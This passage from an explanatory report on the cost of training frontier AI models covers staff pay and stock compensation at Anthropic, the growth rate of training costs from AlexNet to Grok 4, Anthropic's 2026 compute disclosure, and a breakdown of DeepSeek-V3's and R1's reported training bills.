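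Copyright settlements have since required developers to pay for some of the text they had used for free. In the Bartz case, authors sued Anthropic over its use of pirated copies of their books. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing a court report by the authors' lawyers, states that Anthropic made a first settlement payment of $450 million on August 19, 2026. The second is due by September 25, 2027, or within 30 days of a qualifying funding event if that comes sooner. If Anthropic's November 2026 IPO qualifies, the payment will be due in December.

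The first payment alone is eleven times the amortized cost of GPT-4's final run. It belongs in the accounts of the company as a whole rather than those of any one model, because the same books can go into the training data of several models and the payment compensates authors for past copying. Estimates based on a model's chips omit it, and a developer facing several such lawsuits could pay a total comparable to the hardware cost of a major run.

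### What researchers cost in 2026

Pay has risen well beyond the range that Cottier and colleagues used. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates from the company's prospectus that an average employee cost about $107,000 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.28 million a year. That is almost four times the $330,000 median in the earlier estimate. Anthropic's average includes sales and office staff, while Cottier and colleagues counted only researchers, engineers and their managers. AI researchers are among the best-paid people in these companies, so the true gap is probably wider.

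At the new rate, GPT-4's staff cost would rise from $41 million to about $160 million. If nothing else changed, staff would go from 29 percent of development cost to around 60 percent.

Most of the increase seems to come from stock. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) puts Anthropic's stock-based compensation for the quarter at $1.07 billion. If the $1.7 billion in Kabir's calculation includes that sum, as a total for compensation normally would, stock made up 63 percent of pay, compared with about 40 percent in Cottier and colleagues' median case.

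The cost of paying employees in stock depends on when the shares are valued. Accountants generally value shares on the day the company grants them and spread that amount over the years an employee must stay to receive them. If the share price then rises tenfold, the recorded expense stays the same, even though the employee receives ten times as much and other shareholders give up a stake worth ten times as much. The table shows how much the resulting figures differ for Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees.

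| Measure of Anthropic's employee pay | Total | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation expense, third quarter of 2026 (Kabir) | $1.7 billion | $321,000 |
| Stock portion recorded in that quarter (EconoTimes) | $1.07 billion | $202,000 |
| Restricted stock expense still to be recorded, September 30, 2026 (EconoTimes) | $32.3 billion | $6.1 million |
| All outstanding options and restricted stock at the November 2026 offering price (EconoTimes) | $232.5 billion | $43.9 million |

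The last row, which has attracted the most attention, overstates what employees now hold. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the figure multiplies 2.8 billion shares by the offering price of $83. More than a third of the total is restricted stock that employees have not yet worked long enough to receive, and they must pay an average of $2.91 per share, or $5.2 billion altogether, to exercise their options. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, describes the full figure as wealth that employees now hold and adds that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more. The figure also reflects several years of grants and an enormous rise in the company's value, so it does not represent the cost of a year's research.

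Stock options make the development cost of an older model hard to estimate, because their value can change greatly after they are granted. An engineer who joined Anthropic early may have accepted options that looked almost worthless at the time, but at their November 2026 value, that engineer's work may have cost shareholders more than the chips did. Cottier and colleagues noted the same difficulty for OpenAI's early years. The grant-day value is the better choice for a development estimate because it reflects what the company gave up when it decided to build the model. Later gains depend on everything the company did afterward.

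Companies can also leave stock compensation out of the results they emphasize. Anthropic's third-quarter operating margin was negative 3 percent under standard accounting rules and 15 percent on its own adjusted measure. EconoTimes reports that the adjusted measure excludes stock compensation and $1.96 billion in noncash charitable contributions. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that about $2.0 billion in charges came from its donation matching program. The program matches employees' gifts, so it is arguably a staff benefit, and counting it as one would more than double the quarter's staff cost.

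Individual offers have grown even faster than averages. Kabir writes that competition for specialists has pushed yearly packages into seven figures. Meta reportedly recruited one researcher with a package worth more than $1 billion, which exceeds the estimated $800 million purchase price of all the hardware used for GPT-4's final training run. But such packages usually pay out over several years, mostly in stock. This researcher left in September 2026 after one year, so Meta probably paid only part of the sum.

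Even at these rates, staff may account for a smaller share of spending than they did for GPT-4. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute under short-term commitments alone cost $5.0 billion, about three times its total compensation expense, although some of that compute may have been used to serve customers rather than train models.

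## From AlexNet to the models of 2026: how fast the cost has grown

In 2012, three academics trained AlexNet, the best image classifier of its day, for about ten dollars' worth of hardware wear and electricity. The most expensive final training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, cost about $490 million. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models grew by an average factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2023. Evidence for later years is thinner, and the growth rate increasingly depends on whether one tracks the largest models or the most capable ones.

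### Landmark models and their costs

AlexNet set off the current wave of AI research when it won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Its developers at the University of Toronto trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards that sold for around $500 each. The amortized method gives a training cost of roughly $10.

Estimates of training cost can depend heavily on which computing they include. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself for 34 hours on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, while 64 newer TPUs trained its network on the results. At the TPU prices that Cottier and colleagues assume, the run cost about $30,000. The 64 training chips account for less than $1,000 of that, so an estimate that left out the practice games would miss nearly all of the cost.

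The table gives only the cost of final training runs. The GPT-3 figure in the amortized column is the $4 million estimate for the model's whole development divided by 2.2, the usual allowance for experiments.

| Model | Year | Amortized cost | Cloud-price cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | About $10 | – |
| AlphaZero (Go only) | 2017 | About $30,000 | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | About $2 million | $4 million (2024 AI Index) |
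| PaLM, a Google language model | 2022 | – | $12 million (2024 AI Index) |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $40 million (Cottier and colleagues) | $78 million (2024 AI Index) |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | $30 million (Cottier and colleagues) | $191 million (2024 AI Index) |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | $490 million (Epoch AI) | $490 million (Epoch AI) |

Gemini Ultra was cheaper to train than GPT-4 when the hardware is valued at what it cost its owner, but more than twice as expensive when it is valued at cloud rental prices. The order changes because Google rents out TPUs for far more than they cost it.

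GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is missing from the table because estimates of its cost vary too much. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a round figure of $200 million for pretraining, but a footnote gives an expected cost only slightly below Grok 4's. A separate Epoch AI list, based on compute inferred from test scores, puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be 44 million H100 chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, or $89 million at $2 an hour. The range of chip counts and training days described earlier gives $170 million to $790 million at the same price.

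Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100 chip-hours, based on xAI's statements about its predecessor, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much the company had scaled up training. At rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the median cost was $490 million. A second calculation, from hardware depreciation and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, gave the same median. Both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that number, and xAI's public statements were vague. Epoch AI also puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Performing that many 16-bit operations in 246 million chip-hours would take 57 percent utilization, more than large runs usually reach, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

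### The measured growth rate

Early studies of the trend measured compute rather than money. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since AlexNet, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covered more models and found a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. In 2023 Ben Cottier made a first attempt to estimate the trend in dollars. He found that costs had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year across 124 systems, but by a factor of only 1.6 a year for the largest systems since late 2015.

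In the later study, Cottier and colleagues started with 276 notable models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and kept the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive at release. They plotted the logarithm of each model's cost against its publication date and fitted a straight line. The line rises by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which means that cost grew by a factor of about 2.4 each year.

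| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× | 22 |
| Cloud-price cost | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× | 36 |
| Acquisition cost | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× | 40 |

Almost none of this growth is due to general inflation, because the underlying cost data are in constant 2023 dollars. Our World in Data republishes these data in *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025).

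The interval compounds into a wide range of costs. Over eight years, growth of 2.0 times a year multiplies the cost by 256, growth of 2.4 times by about 1,100, and growth of 2.9 times by about 5,000. The interval applies to the average trend, and individual models lie far from that trend. Publication date accounts for 58 percent of the variation in the logarithm of amortized cost.

Even so, the growth rate is better established than the cost of any one model. An error that doubles every estimate raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. Cottier and colleagues varied the depreciation rate and the assumed delay between buying chips and using them, and neither change significantly affected the growth rate. An error that grows or shrinks over time would change the slope, and the TPU prices may contain one. The study values every TPU generation from 2015 to 2021 at slightly over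 $5,000 per chip, while the price of Nvidia's best training chips rose from $5,000 in 2014 to $15,000 in 2020. Models trained on TPUs therefore probably pull down the recent end of the line, and without them the growth rate rises to about 3. That figure is more relevant to a developer that has to buy from Nvidia, because the lower one also reflects Google's ability to make its own chips.

The choice of models also affects the estimated growth rate, but usually not by much. Taking the top 3, 5 or 20 models at each date instead of the top 10 gives similar results. Selecting models by their distance from the long-run compute trend gives a lower growth rate because it excludes many of the small early models. Drawing a line between famous models makes growth look too fast instead. From AlexNet to GPT-4, the cost rose about four-million-fold in ten and a half years, or more than fourfold a year.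 But that rate mostly reflects how little AlexNet's developers spent, since they used affordable gaming hardware and the model became famous for its accuracy.

### Why compute grows faster than cost

A developer's bill rises more slowly than its compute because each dollar buys more FLOP every year:

Growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year and training compute by a factor of about 4. FLOP per dollar therefore improves by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At these rates, a model trained with 100 times the compute of one released a little over three years earlier costs about 18 times as much to train.

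The depreciation formula assumes that chips improve by a factor of 1.38 a year for the same money. That rate is for 32-bit arithmetic and seems too slow to explain the gap, but developers also moved to 16-bit numbers and to chips with special circuits for them. According to the list prices and speeds that Cottier and colleagues collected, Nvidia's P100 delivered 19 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second for $5,699 in 2016, and its A100 delivered 312 trillion for $15,000 in 2020. That is a sixfold gain per dollar in just under four years, or 1.6 times a year, which explains most of the difference.

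Training runs have also grown longer, by a factor of about 1.2 a year, so a developer can perform more FLOP with the same cluster. This lowers the acquisition cost for a given amount of compute but barely affects the amortized cost. With amortized cost growing 2.4 times a year and training time 1.2 times, acquisition cost should grow about 2 times a year. Cottier and colleagues measured 2.5 times and attribute the gap to the analyses covering different models.

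Newer figures fit the same formula. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.43, close to the factor of 1.49 by which AI chips' performance per dollar has improved each year since 2023. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. When it is flat, a developer that wants five times the compute has to pay about five times as much. Companies renting H100s in 2026 even paid more per FLOP, because rental prices rose over the year.

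### Whether the trend has held since 2023

Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5x per year is above the earlier study's 90 percent interval, which suggests that cost growth has accelerated. But part of the increase may come from the different models sampled. The newer compute trend follows the top five language models since 2020, while the 2.4x figure comes from the top ten models of every kind since 2016, including game-playing systems and image generators.

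The record runs give a rough independent check on the growth rate. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025. If the estimates of their amortized costs are comparable, the record cost grew by a factor of 2.9 a year. The cloud-price estimates, $78 million for GPT-4 and $490 million for Grok 4, give a factor of 2.2. Both rates are reasonably close to the original trend, and neither supports a factor of 3.5 a year.

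Growth seems to have slowed after that. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Over three years and four months, that is a factor of 2 a year. At 2.4 times a year, GPT-4's $40 million would have grown to about $740 million by then, and at 3.5 times a year, to $2.6 billion. The pause in compute has been even longer. Epoch AI puts Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and in September 2026 it still described Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known run.

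A developer may have trained a model larger than any known one without saying so, and a database of public models would not contain it. But only a few companies could have done this, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have given reasons to think that they spent 2025 and much of 2026 improving their models in other ways.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Its final training run very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although OpenAI disclosed neither figure.

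Epoch AI attributes this to new ways of training models to reason, which researchers found around September 2024 and which made post-training much more productive. Until that year, most developers had spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Now tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it was far cheaper. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add only $4 million. The developer could instead use the new techniques to match the original model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, for about a ninth of the original cost. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between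 tests.

This explains why OpenAI could use a smaller training run, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 and get an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning experiments cost more on a larger model, and suitable tasks take time to design. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users, which may have influenced the decision, though Epoch AI is unsure how much.

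Measurements published in 2026 support the main part of this account. GPT-4.5 had a pretraining loss of 0.876, clearly better than the 0.902 of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released two months later. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. These figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two companies' disclosures. GPT-4o and its successor o1 are a cleaner comparison because their losses were almost identical, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5.

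Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller.

Epoch AI expected the pause to be short, and forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, its cost would rise from $2 million to $200 million in eight months. Post-training would then cost as much as pretraining, and further growth would raise the total cost. Epoch AI also gave reasons for doubt, including shortages of good training text and of tasks for reinforcement learning.

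OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but nobody outside the company can say whether the forecast was right. The best clue is an indirect one from the evaluation group METR, which estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Much larger pretraining runs would produce such a drop, but so would better data or algorithms, and Anthropic's experience in the same year shows how much difference those can make.

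### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

When Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses on December 4, 2026, he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. He credits rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get the same performance from less compute. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

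Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure and said many of the models had used far less. The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that links to McCandlish's clarification.

Because the disclosure covers only "most" models, it gives an upper bound on training compute for the typical Claude model of 2026 but little information about the most expensive one, which may be an exception. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. He suggests 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.

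By the conversion used for GPT-4, training at the ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $205 million on H100s at November 2026 prices, or more if reinforcement learning took much of the compute. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would count as "far less", would cost around $60 million with ordinary pretraining. Anthropic also trains on chips other than Nvidia's, and its costs may be lower than these figures.

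Some outside estimates now look too high, though by less in dollars than in FLOP. Epoch AI had guessed 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, with a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, and labeled the number speculative. That model dates from 2025, so Kaplan's statement does not directly contradict the guess, but it makes the lower end more likely. At $2 an hour, the central guess implies a cost of $208 million and the bottom of the range $69 million. Nesov had put the early versions of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, the work of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure he considered a quarter of the FLOP, but assumed that Anthropic had used 16-bit arithmetic, which is about half as fast, so his hardware guess fell only by half, to 25,000 H100s.

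### What the disclosure means for other developers' costs

The disclosure casts the most doubt on estimates that infer training compute from test scores. These estimates already tended to be too high for newer models, which is why Epoch AI had declined to estimate the compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way.

Better algorithms at other labs largely don't affect estimates based on chips and training time. If xAI ran its cluster for 246 million chip-hours, better algorithms at Anthropic don't change what Grok 4 cost to train. But chip counts are rare where they would be most useful. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and rates its estimates for 9 of them as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. The 9 include models from Meta, xAI, Nvidia and several Chinese companies, but none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

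Correcting every other developer's figure by the same factor would be a mistake. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he acknowledges that it cannot see their data. If he is right, other companies need more compute for an equally good model, and estimates of their costs could be about right even where those for Claude were too high. It would be reasonable to lower the bottom of the range for OpenAI and Google, perhaps by a factor of two to four, and leave estimates based on chip counts unchanged.

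The disclosure also conflicts with an older projection by Epoch AI, which extended the compute trend and estimated that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. If a leading developer kept most of its 2026 releases below that threshold, the projection was probably too high, although undisclosed models make a firm count impossible.

The 2.4-fold trend is still valid, because its data end in 2023 and it tracks the most compute-intensive models. Training compute has grown much more slowly for the most capable models. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than five times what GPT-4 used roughly three years earlier, or growth of at most 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI had noticed the same pattern by 2025, when most leading models had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the largest runs were growing fivefold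 each year.

This slower growth may not last. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model to January 2027, and Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the largest known run to date. Smaller final runs have not reduced the company's overall demand for chips either. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

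## DeepSeek-V3: what a $5.6 million training bill leaves out

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that came close to the best American models on many tests, and reported that training it cost $5.576 million. Outsiders had to estimate the costs of GPT-4 and Grok 4, but DeepSeek published this figure itself, along with the number of chip-hours and the assumed price per chip-hour. The figure covers only the final training run, priced at cloud rental rates. In January 2025, investors and journalists compared it with American figures that covered different costs.

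### Checking the arithmetic

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the bill into three stages. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
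| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The pretraining chip-hours, spread across DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, come to 54 days, which is consistent with the company's statement that pretraining took less than two months.

The model's size provides another check on the reported chip-hours. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule used for GPT-4, that takes 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in the reported chip-hours, each chip must have averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 35 percent of its 16-bit peak, which is normal for a large run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is much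 lower than DeepSeek's mainly because it assumes a price of about $1.16 per chip-hour.

These checks would not expose a false token count. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts the $5.6 million at face value but points out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the amount of training text. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* notes that DeepSeek did not rent the servers, so the price is also hypothetical. At $2.95 an hour, the November 2026 rental price of an H100, the same chip-hours would cost $8.2 million.

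### Why the run took so few chip-hours

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with similar or slightly worse performance, took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is eleven times as many as V3. Llama also uses eleven times as many parameters for each token, because all 405 billion are active, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. V3's smaller number of active parameters therefore explains nearly the whole difference in GPU hours.

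A mixture-of-experts model needs less computation but is harder to run efficiently. Within a layer, V3 selects eight of many blocks of parameters, called experts, to process each token. If it selects the same few too often, the chips that hold them fall behind while others wait. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead made overloaded experts less likely to be selected, and underused ones more likely, after every training step.

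The experts are also spread across servers, so the chips must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek found that this exchange took about as long as the calculations, which could have left the chips idle half the time. Its engineers scheduled the work so that chips could send data for one batch while doing the calculations for another. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because connections between servers carried less than a third as much data per second as those within a server.

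Finally, DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic for most multiplications, but V3's chips averaged no more useful FLOP per second than those in a good 16-bit run. The 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling seem mostly to have made up for slow connections and the overhead of the experts.

### What DeepSeek excluded

DeepSeek said the total covers only the official training of V3, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with and without some feature to see whether it helps.

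One such experiment in the technical report gives a sense of the missing cost. Before relying on 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek tested them on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and found that the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result. The larger model resembled DeepSeek-V2, which has about 21 billion active parameters, so training it on a trillion tokens would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4 percent of V3's total. The comparison needed a run in each format, so settling this one design question took roughly 8 percent as much compute as the final run, or about $400,000 at V3's cost per FLOP.

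The $10,000 for post-training is also lower than it would have been for a developer starting from nothing. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by training it on the output of a model from its R1 series, and the bill excludes the cost of producing that model.

### The reaction in January 2025

The bill drew most of its attention after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in one day, erasing $589 billion of its market value. The Edge Singapore reported that this was the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, more than double the previous record of about $279 billion. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent that day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

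*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) attributes the sell-off in Nvidia's stock to doubts about heavy investment in AI infrastructure. If a company could train a leading model on 2,048 chips in two months, its competitors might not need the hundreds of thousands they were ordering.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. That would put the others at $280 million each, more than three times the cloud-price estimate for GPT-4.

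The day after the crash, Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it omitted research, experiments, algorithms and data, PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports. The criticism applies more to the headlines than to DeepSeek, which stated the assumed price and what the total excluded beside the total itself. DeepSeek promoted the number by writing that training had cost "only" $5.576 million, but it also disclosed far more than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had about their competing models. Its chief executive had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

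### Amodei's reply

In his essay, published two days after the crash, Amodei rejected the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model most often compared with V3, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about four to nine times as much as V3. Amodei did not say how Anthropic calculated the figure, though he was comparing it with the cost of a single model, not all of the company's research.

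He then argued that a saving of this size was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about 4 a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper to train. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, which he thought accounted for another factor of 2 in cost. By this reasoning, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as American models developed a year earlier, which would make DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

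The conclusion depends on rough numbers. Amodei elsewhere puts V3 seven to ten months behind the American models. Over that period his fourfold rate, itself a guess, would cut costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 with the allowance for quality. V3 would be on the trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million, and ahead of it if Sonnet cost more. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, because he runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China. Still, his Sonnet figure rules out a fiftyfold gap between these two models, unless Anthropic's accounting was very different from DeepSeek's.

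He also thought investors had drawn the wrong conclusion about Nvidia. He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies keep spending and train better models, because better models are worth so much to them.

### The same model under other definitions

DeepSeek's total hardware was far larger than the cluster that trained V3. Amodei cites a SemiAnalysis report that the company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and less powerful H20s. He could not confirm the number, but estimated that this many chips would cost about $1 billion and guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many.

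His estimate implies a price of $20,000 per chip, or $41 million for the 2,048 chips used to train V3. If that price excludes the servers and network, which roughly doubled the cost of GPT-4's chips, the acquisition cost was about $84 million. The method used for GPT-4 gives a much lower amortized cost of $1.5 million to $2.8 million, including about $240,000 for energy, assuming the chips had already lost value for a year and a half.

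The table compares these figures with those for American models. The V3 figures in the last two rows are rough calculations from Amodei's estimate of the fleet's cost, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them.

| What the figures count | DeepSeek-V3 | American model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, at $2 per chip-hour | $5.6 million | $62 million (Llama 3.1 405B) | 11 |
| Final run, at the rental prices of its time | $5.6 million | $78 million (GPT-4, 2024 AI Index) | 14 |
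| Training cost, method not stated for the American model | $5.6 million | $20–50 million (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amodei) | 4–9 |
| Final run, amortized hardware and energy | $1.5–2.8 million | $40 million (GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues) | 14–27 |
| Purchase of all hardware used in the final run | $41–84 million | $800 million (GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues) | 10–20 |

The comparison with Llama is the most reliable because both developers disclosed their chip-hours and the models came out within months of each other. The GPT-4 rows compare the same kind of cost, but part of the difference comes from more than two years of progress in chips. On H100s at $2 an hour, GPT-4's training compute would cost about $30 million, only about five times V3's bill.

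Comparing the $5.6 million with an American company's yearly spending or its investment in data centers was a mistake. The equivalent for DeepSeek would be its reported $1 billion chip fleet. At the depreciation rate used for GPT-4, those chips would lose about $280 million in value in a year, fifty times the V3 bill. The final run would have taken less than 1 percent of the chip-hours available to DeepSeek in a year. DeepSeek could have used the rest for research, other models and serving users, but outsiders do not know in what proportions.

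Development cost is harder to recalculate. Experiments are usually assumed to take 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, which would cost $7 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's assumed price, before staff. Pay could be a larger share of the total for V3 than for GPT-4 because V3's computing was so cheap. A hypothetical team of 100 researchers earning $100,000 each would cost $10 million a year, nearly twice the bill for the final run. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The lower estimates are plausible for development or for buying the cluster, but the highest would probably have to include much of the company's other hardware.

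### R1 and its $294,000

When *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek added the cost of the reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a total of 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour.

Most of it, $202,000, went to R1-Zero, a preliminary model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Its average accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training. Training R1 itself cost $82,000, and generating example answers for fine-tuning cost $10,000. The total excludes the cost of V3, earlier experiments on a smaller model, and the people who checked the examples.

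TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* contrasts the $294,000 with Altman's remark that OpenAI's foundation models had cost more than $100 million. The DeepSeek figure covers only one stage of training, while Altman's covers whole models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. A fairer comparison would be with the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's o1, whose cost OpenAI has not published. That stage may also have cost little, since Amodei wrote in January 2025 that all developers were still spending little on reinforcement learning and that $1 million was enough for huge gains.

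### DeepSeek's models of 2026

DeepSeek disclosed less about the cost of its next generation of models. In describing pretraining, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives model sizes and token counts but no chip-hours or prices. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. If DeepSeek's chips did as much useful work per hour as they had for V3, pretraining took 7.9 million chip-hours and would cost $16 million at $2 an hour, or $23 million at the H100 price of November 2026. The true cost may be higher, because DeepSeek had trouble keeping the training stable and trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields before combining them into one.

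In September 2026 a smaller model, V4.1-Flash, replaced V4-Pro. DeepSeek (2026) reports that it scores higher than V4-Pro on benchmarks and credits new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning. The model uses 8 billion parameters to read a token and 16 billion to write one, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Even if every token used all 16 billion parameters, pretraining would take 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the same assumptions as before, that would cost about $7 million, less than half as much as V4-Pro's pretraining.

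The best-known cost claim about DeepSeek's 2026 models is about inference. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reports that V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, was more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That ratio depends on each company's price per token and how many tokens its model generates, so it can't be used to estimate either model's training cost.

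## OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai: the final run as a share of research compute

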